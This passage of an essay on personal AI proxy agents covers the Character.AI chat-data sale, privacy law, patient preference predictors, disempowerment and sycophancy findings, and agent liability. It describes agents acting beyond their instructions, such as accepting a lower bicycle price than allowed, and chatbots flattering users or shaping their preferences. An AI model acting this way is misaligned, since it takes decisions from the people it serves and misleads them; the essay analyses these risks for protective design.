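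There is little evidence on what these defences achieve together. Liu tested three simpler measures on one model: a checklist of duties, a set of protective instructions and a block on unauthorised commitments. None significantly raised the share of negotiations that ended correctly and without a breach, and the protective instructions lowered it by seven percentage points.

### The sale of Character.AI

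Even a user who makes sensible choices about her agent can lose control of her records if the company that holds them fails. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), Character.AI let people talk for weeks or months with invented characters, including "therapists", and kept every exchange on its servers. The company had about 12 million monthly active users when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

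Many users had reason to think their chats were confidential. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character that told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Character.AI's privacy policy was less clear. It stated that the company didn't sell personal information for money, but the company argued in court that the policy allowed it to transfer user data along with the business, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

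This ambiguity mattered because US bankruptcy law normally requires an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court before a company can sell personal data that its policy forbids passing to outsiders. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman on 27 October, according to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider one. By the end of November the court had ordered the appointment, according to North Carolina's attorney general, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

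Character.AI's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions on user data that 39 states and Washington, D.C. had asked for (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been registered in Delaware the day before and offered $10 million in cash. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

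Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale on 23 November, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) gives their reasons. The package included the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included internet addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given users it flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests. The attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

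The auction raised the price. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (The News International, 2026, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...*). That is about $1.50 for each US account in the original package, and it also covers the brand, apps and AI models. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. The buyer's owner is Octave Fund I, a venture fund in New York, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

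The terms for children also improved. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to the buyer. It can keep that promise only for users it knows are under 18, so it may miss children who gave a false age. Adults' chats will move with the platform so that adults can keep using their accounts. The buyer is "committed" to high privacy standards, but the announcement includes no specific duty to delete data on request and no ban on resale. The court still has to approve the sale, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

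An earlier case suggests that a state's objections may not be enough to stop a sale. In 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved the $305 million sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe to a nonprofit led by one of 23andMe's founders. California objected that the sale broke a state law requiring customers' consent, according to Word & Brown's *California AG Says 23andme Sale ‘Does Not Comply’ With State Law*. That September, the state was still asking a federal judge to undo the sale, Geoghegan (2025) reported in *23andMe's Ch. 11 Sale Flouted State Privacy Law, Calif. Says*.

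If the company behind a proxy failed, the consequences could be worse. Character.AI had what people typed into it, while the company behind a proxy may also have standing permission to open Nina's inbox and spend her money. She can cancel that permission through her email provider and bank, but she can't take back copies of her data that have already been made.

### What the law gives the user

Nina's rights depend on where she lives. The European Union has a general data protection law, the GDPR. The United States has no federal equivalent, though California and many other states have their own laws.

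| What Nina may want | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| To see her data | A right of access, which includes conclusions drawn about her | A right to know what a business has collected, including inferences |
| To take it elsewhere | A machine-readable copy of the data she provided | A copy in a portable format |
| To have it deleted | A right to erasure, with exceptions such as legal claims | A right to delete what a business collected from her, with exceptions |
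| To limit its reuse | New uses must fit the original purpose or have their own legal basis; health data has extra protection | A right to stop its sale and to limit some uses of sensitive data |

Europe's right to a portable copy of personal data does not cover the provider's own inferences, so Nina could move her emails to a new agent but perhaps not the profile that made her old agent useful. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has added similar rights over data from connected devices such as watches and cars.

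Regulators enforce some of these limits. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their personal data across services, as Wang and colleagues describe. The California Attorney General's *Privacy & Identity Theft* lists settlements with the retailer Sephora and the television service Sling TV after investigations into whether companies let people opt out of the sale of their data. US federal law also forbids companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

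US law generally protects what Nina tells her lawyer in confidence, but it has no comparable general rule for what she tells a chatbot, so an opponent in a lawsuit can ask for her chats if they are relevant. Deleting them may not help. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep even the chats its users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. OpenAI's general duty to keep deleted chats lasted until September.

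Some legal scholars want companies that hold such data to be "information fiduciaries", with a duty not to use what people tell them against those people. The main objection, as Yang and Nyarko summarise it, is that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Defenders reply that the law already governs people with duties to several parties. The objection is strongest for an agent paid by advertisers or through sales commission, and weaker for a service like the one Yang and Nyarko tested, which helped two people improve a deal and made no money from their secrets.

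### A checklist

Nina can do most of these checks in an afternoon, and should repeat them whenever she connects a new account.

- List every account the agent can open, and disconnect those that none of last month's tasks needed.
- Request a full copy of the data the provider holds. Compare it with the memory summary, and look for conclusions she never stated.
- Ask for drafts to an airline, an insurer and an employer about the same trip. Each draft should contain only what that recipient needs.
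- Repeat each request five times, because a fact may slip out only once.
- Put an invented detail in the agent's memory, such as a false club membership number, and search the messages it sends over the next month for that number.
- Require approval for any message that contains health, financial or identity details, and for the first message to a new recipient.
- Check whether the agent reads web pages and strangers' emails with the same model that can see private records.
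- Delete a note, then ask a question that the agent could answer only from that note.
- Find out what the provider's policy allows in a merger, sale or bankruptcy, and whether users can delete their data before it moves.
- Keep a list, outside the agent, of where to cancel its access to email, bank and shopping accounts.

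## Checking that the user still decides

Nina may lose control of her own decisions even if her agent keeps every secret and opens only the accounts it needs. This can happen in three ways, which need different tests.

| How the proxy weakens her agency | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It decides wrongly | It declines a dinner she wanted to go to | She writes down her own choice before she sees the proxy's |
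| It decides rightly but without her authority | It declines a dinner she would have declined, though she had asked to approve every reply | For each action in the log, someone looks for the instruction or rule that allowed it |
| It changes what she wants | After a year of polite refusals, she no longer cares about dinners | The company compares users with similar people who don't have the proxy yet |

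As in Liu's bargaining test, the tester judges whether the reply was authorised separately from the result, so an unauthorised reply fails even if Nina agrees with it.

Changes in what users want are the hardest to detect, because people also change without a proxy. A company could give the proxy to 1,000 people picked at random from a waiting list and have another 1,000 wait a year. Suppose 30% of the first group and 25% of the second lose interest in seeing friends. That difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Nina can't learn from the comparison whether she is one of the people affected. It also can't show whether the change is bad, since some people may be glad to give up dinners they never enjoyed.

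### A predictor for patients who can't speak

The fullest debate about letting a model choose as a particular person would comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes can't ask the patient. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman who has severe brain damage because her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and is fed artificially. She left no advance directive (a record of the treatment she would want), and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have chosen.

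Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model fine-tuned on one patient's medical records, emails, questionnaire answers and other writing. Doctors and relatives could ask it which treatment the patient would choose, how much say she would give her family, and how sure she would be.

The case for a P4 starts with the failings of the present system. Most people never write an advance directive, and an existing one may not cover the situation that arises, so relatives have to guess. When the best treatment is medically unclear, their guesses are only slightly better than chance, and many of them find the responsibility distressing. In one survey, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often relatives don't know a patient's wishes.

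An older proposal was to predict a patient's choice from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this treats her as a member of a group. A P4 would use her own words, so it might predict that she would want feeding to continue even if most women like her would not.

Researchers have since tested parts of the idea.

| Test | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
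| Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | 1,811 people in Switzerland | Predict whether each would want resuscitation | Up to 70.6% correct |
| Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* | 15 people in Singapore | Decide about resuscitation in five scenarios | 86.7% agreement |
| *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026) | 50 artificial patients, based on real cancer patients' answers | Choose between two treatments | About 70% correct |

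The strongest result is the Swiss one, in which Starke and colleagues trained three models that each predicted people's wishes better than their partners did. But one model used only demographic data, so a model doesn't need to know much about an individual to predict better than a partner. None of the three was a language model.

The 86.7% comes from a much easier test. Participants entered their preferences just before GPT-4o made its decisions, and some scenarios, such as having only weeks to live, may lead most people to the same answer. Results from artificial patients can't show whether GPT-4 would understand a real patient.

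Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who invented the P4, answer their published critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They hope that interviews about medical values could raise accuracy to about 85%, the figure Park and colleagues first reported for survey answers, although a model can achieve most of that accuracy without any information about the person. Their own prototype was still unfinished in April 2026.

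### Why a prediction isn't consent

Consent is something a person does, so even if Nina's neighbour is 95% sure that she would lend him her car, he has to ask before he takes it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits the usual standard for making decisions for incapacitated adults into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. A more accurate model helps answer only the factual question.

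Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also predict what the patient would want, and that nobody thinks this disrespects the patient. They would also let people decide in advance whether they want a P4, which records it may use and how much weight it should have. Someone who agrees to this has consented to the method, but not to the particular treatment. The original proposal lists several options for patients who never gave permission, including asking relatives or not using a P4 at all, but doesn't choose between them.

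This is a good reply in the case of a patient in a coma, because every alternative also involves guessing. It doesn't justify the same practice for Nina, who can answer a message. The better her proxy predicts her answers, the more tempting it is to skip asking, but the fact that she would have agreed doesn't mean she did.

Another objection is that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues think this holds the P4 to a higher standard than relatives, who may know that a patient would refuse treatment but not why. They also suggest that a P4 could cite evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. That would help if someone checked that the email exists, but a language model can still produce a convincing reason that played no part in its prediction.

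Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, proposes a search tool that would find a patient's relevant statements, such as emails, and show them to the family. It would quote each statement with its date and source, and group them by whether they support or oppose the treatment. Marchegiani argues that if the patient's records contain her views on the treatment, a model that retells them is unnecessary, and it leaves out the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If the records don't contain her views, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's text while sounding like her.

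The search tool is the better choice when clear statements exist. But Marchegiani's two cases leave out many situations in between. A patient may never have mentioned feeding tubes, yet have refused two operations because she feared depending on others. Relatives would have to infer her wishes from that, and a model might do it better. A sensible design would quote the evidence first, then give any prediction separately, stating how uncertain it is.

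The order matters because people find it hard to go against a confident answer. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a P4 worked as well as its inventors hope, relatives and doctors might feel morally or even legally bound to follow it, and could then no longer choose what they believed was best for the patient. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to be optional and to support a decision that people still make.

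### Patients who change their minds

Even a perfect record of what someone wanted can be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. If 30% of patients reversed a yes-or-no choice, a model that reproduced every patient's earlier answer would be right for only 70% of them.

Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on old memories, and that advance directives may be many years old. A P4 could be more current than either because it could include records from the patient's last weeks, when her family may not have seen her. But a very ill person may write little, and what she writes may reflect a bad night.

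More data can't settle whether a person's earlier or present preferences should count. Suppose a woman wrote at 60 that she would refuse antibiotics if she ever had severe dementia. At 80 she has it, and she enjoys music and her garden. A P4 trained on her earlier writing would correctly report the refusal. Earp and colleagues say that doctors should also ask about the patient's present attitudes, but the P4 is designed to represent the person she was when she could last decide for herself.

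They also agree with a critic that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen another. For example, it shouldn't rule out a drip only because she was terrified of needles. This is humane, but someone has to decide which of her choices were really hers. A company that applied the same idea to Nina could override a refusal by calling it a passing fear.

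### A proxy that learns from its own acts

An everyday proxy can make an old preference permanent. Suppose Nina accepted 40 of her last 100 dinner invitations, and her proxy treats all invitations alike and always takes the likelier option, so it declines the next 100. If the system saves those refusals as Nina's choices, her record shows 40 acceptances out of 200, and after another 100 invitations it shows 40 out of 300. The proxy's confidence that she would decline has risen from 60% to 87%, although it has learned nothing new about her. If it asks her only when it is unsure, it will ask less often.

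Friends who hear "no" every time also stop inviting her, so even a proxy that later learned she wanted company would have fewer invitations to accept. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, point to similar feedback loops in recommender systems, which can narrow a person's tastes over time. Unlike a recommender, which leaves the user to click, a proxy may act before she knows there was a choice.

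In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) describe this as intercepting a person's initiative. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. They see the self as continually forming through relationships and activities, so an assistant that takes over some of those activities also affects who the person becomes. Designers often want an assistant to avoid surprising its user. That is a good rule when a proxy spends Nina's money, but a proxy that always follows it will seldom introduce her to anything new.

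The simplest remedy is to record who made each decision. The log should separate choices the user made before seeing a suggestion, suggestions the user approved, and actions the proxy took without the user seeing them. The proxy should learn mainly from the first group, give less weight to approvals, and ignore the third group. Otherwise it may mistake the user's habit of pressing "approve" for a preference.

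Periodic correction also requires new choices that the user makes without seeing the agent's suggestions. If Nina's agent handles 30 messages a day, it could pass a random 5% to her without a suggestion, or about 45 a month. If the agent records its own predictions without showing her and they match 80% of her answers, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. That sample is large enough to show that the agent has become much worse, but too small to identify one outdated habit.

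| Correction can mend | Correction can't mend |
|---|---|
| A preference that is out of date | A friendship that faded after too many refusals |
| A wrong lesson from one bad week | A message that someone has already read |
| Refusals that the system recorded as hers | Invitations that never came |
| A rule that she no longer wants | A change in her wishes that the proxy itself caused |

The last and most awkward problem is that the proxy may change the person who reviews its decisions. If it has made Nina less sociable, she will approve its refusals for that reason. We can tell from her old answers that she has changed, but not whether the proxy caused it or whether she should change back. This is also a problem for Gwern's guardian angels, which would ask their users fewer questions as they learned.

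### How often people hand over their judgement

The best evidence from real use concerns ordinary chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025, looking for three kinds of "disempowerment". In reality distortion, the user comes to believe something false. In value judgement distortion, the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong. In action distortion, the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. The table's rates of severe disempowerment potential are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

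| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The figure for action can be higher in the last column because that column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Mild potential was far more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Severe reliance, in which someone says they can't get through the day without the AI, appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, according to The Biggish.

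These averages include programming, which made up about 40% of use and carried little risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. A personal proxy would do much of its work in this area. Some users sent romantic interests or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me".

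Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so a company that trains a proxy on user approval could make the problem worse. In Project Deal, people didn't reliably notice when a weaker agent had served them. Some of the users who gave a thumbs-up may have liked what was bad for them, but we can't tell how many from the ratings, because a user who wants to defer to Claude may be content with the result.

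The true rates could be higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they missed anyone who regretted a message and never told Claude. They also relied on a model to do the rating. Its ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale. Moderate and severe cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause.

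Sharma and colleagues rate action distortion potential as severe when a user hands over many decisions and actions in many areas of life. A busy personal agent could meet that description while doing exactly what its owner wants. The researchers don't consider it harmful in itself to defer to an AI or to lose a skill, such as navigating by the stars once people have GPS. In their view, the harm begins when the actions no longer fit the person's values.

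Training can reduce flattery, which is one of the causes. Willison (2026) quotes figures from a later Anthropic study of people seeking personal guidance, in which Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on this kind of guidance and halved the rate in relationship conversations compared with Opus 4.6. A less flattering adviser is safer, but these figures don't measure what happens when an agent sends the message itself.

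### Loyalty, control and limits

Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that an assistant should put its user's interests first, minimise conflicts of interest and disclose any that remain. They based this on the fiduciary duty of a doctor or lawyer, who must act in the patient's or client's interest even when doing otherwise would pay better. Nina's agent would breach such a duty if it recommended a more expensive coat because the shop pays the agent's developer a commission.

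A legal duty would give Nina something to enforce, which a promise in an advertisement may not. Merely disclosing a conflict of interest would protect her much less, because she would have to read the notice and work out how the conflict had affected each recommendation. But even an agent with no conflict of interest has to decide which of her wishes comes first when they change from one day to the next, as a gambler's may.

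In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar warn that agents run by the big platforms would increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They want "agent advocates" that users control. To support these, they call for public access to computing power and capable models, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking such agents.

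User control addresses a weakness in the fiduciary proposal, since a company that breaks its duty may be hard to catch, while a user can replace an agent she controls. But she also takes on more responsibility. An agent on Nina's own computer can entrench her old habits as thoroughly as Meta's could, and she might have nobody to turn to when it fails. The two proposals work better together, with companies that run agents owing their users a duty of loyalty and users having a practical right to leave.

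Neither proposal sets a limit on what an agent should do for a user who controls it. Kirk and colleagues suggested in 2023 that limits should come from three levels. Governments would set restrictions that nobody can switch off, companies could add their own, and users would adjust the model within them. So the law might forbid Nina's proxy from helping with fraud, its maker might forbid it from pretending to be human, and Nina could decide how blunt it is with her brother.

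The user's level is the hardest to get right. Kirk and colleagues' later paper lists greater autonomy among the benefits of personalisation and dependency among its risks, and the same feature can produce both. It also warns that a model adapted to someone's behaviour may not serve her in ways she would endorse on reflection. A company could set default limits that Nina can change, such as a monthly review of refusals, and delay riskier changes by a day. That would protect her from a passing impulse without giving the company the final say.

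### Who answers for what a proxy agrees to

Software isn't a legal person, so a shop can't sue Nina's agent. In most American states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets programs make contracts even if no person has reviewed the terms. If Nina sets up an agent to buy things and it buys a sofa, she will usually have to honour the deal.

Cases are harder when the agent exceeds its instructions. If a human agent does this, the law may still hold the principal to the contract if the principal gave the other side reason to think the agent had authority. Suppose Nina tells her AI agent to ask before taking less than $75 for her bicycle, and it accepts $65. The buyer knows only that she put the agent in charge of the sale. A court could well hold Nina to the sale by the same reasoning, although few cases have tested this. A human agent might then have to compensate her, but an AI agent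 has no money to do so.

The Act does let people cancel some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 11 chairs instead of one on a site that gives no chance to correct the error. It wasn't written for a buyer whose own program makes the mistake. European consumers have broader protection because they can return most online purchases within 14 days, even if a program chose them. This right doesn't cover hotel bookings or tickets for a particular date.

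In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the company's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nina would probably also fail if she made that argument about her agent.

A user might try to recover her loss from the agent's maker, but the terms of service often limit what the maker owes. A new EU directive, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects that cause injury, damage property or destroy personal data, but it doesn't cover a purely financial loss such as a bad price. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) note that there is no global consensus on who is to blame for an agent's poor decisions, including those the user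 approved. A user who presses "approve" will usually find it harder to deny responsibility, even if she didn't understand what she was approving.

Sim and colleagues explain that when doctors in Singapore decide about resuscitation, they must consider the patient's best interests but don't have to follow a care plan or even a legally appointed proxy. A P4's answer could therefore only be one more piece of evidence in that decision.

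### Choosing a delegation level

Sim and colleagues define a high-risk decision by how much a person could lose, financially or emotionally, and how hard the decision would be to reverse. Those two measures are also a good starting point for judging everyday tasks.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Act within set limits: reorder groceries | Act after approval: send a refusal to a friend |
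| Large loss | Act after approval: buy a refundable flight | Advise or draft: accept a job, sell a home |

The price alone can be a misleading guide to whether a purchase is worth checking. Suppose Nina can return a $200 coat for $8 and 20 minutes of her time, while a $200 concert ticket is non-refundable. If her time is worth 40 cents a minute, a wrong coat costs her $16 and a wrong ticket $200. With a 2% chance of error, the expected loss is 32 cents for the coat and $4 for the ticket. A one-minute check costs 40 cents, so it is worthwhile for the ticket but not quite for the coat.

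Some decisions need stricter treatment than this calculation suggests.

- Add up small actions. Fifty purchases of $20 come to $1,000, so a limit on each purchase needs a weekly limit as well.
- Count what other people could lose. Nina can apologise for a cruel message, but her sister can't unread it.
- Let the agent act on its own reading of her wishes only where she can undo the result cheaply, will see it in time and has tested the agent on similar decisions.
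- Keep decisions about friends, work and beliefs at "advise" or "draft", even when each one is small. Their effects accumulate, and Nina may not notice that they have changed her.
- Don't let a prediction replace consent while the person can still be asked. For medical decisions after that point, use a predictor only as evidence, and preferably only if she agreed to it beforehand.
- Make every standing permission expire after three months. Before renewing one, Nina should make a few of those decisions herself without seeing the agent's suggestion.
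- Lower the level at once if the agent acts without authority, even if she likes the result.
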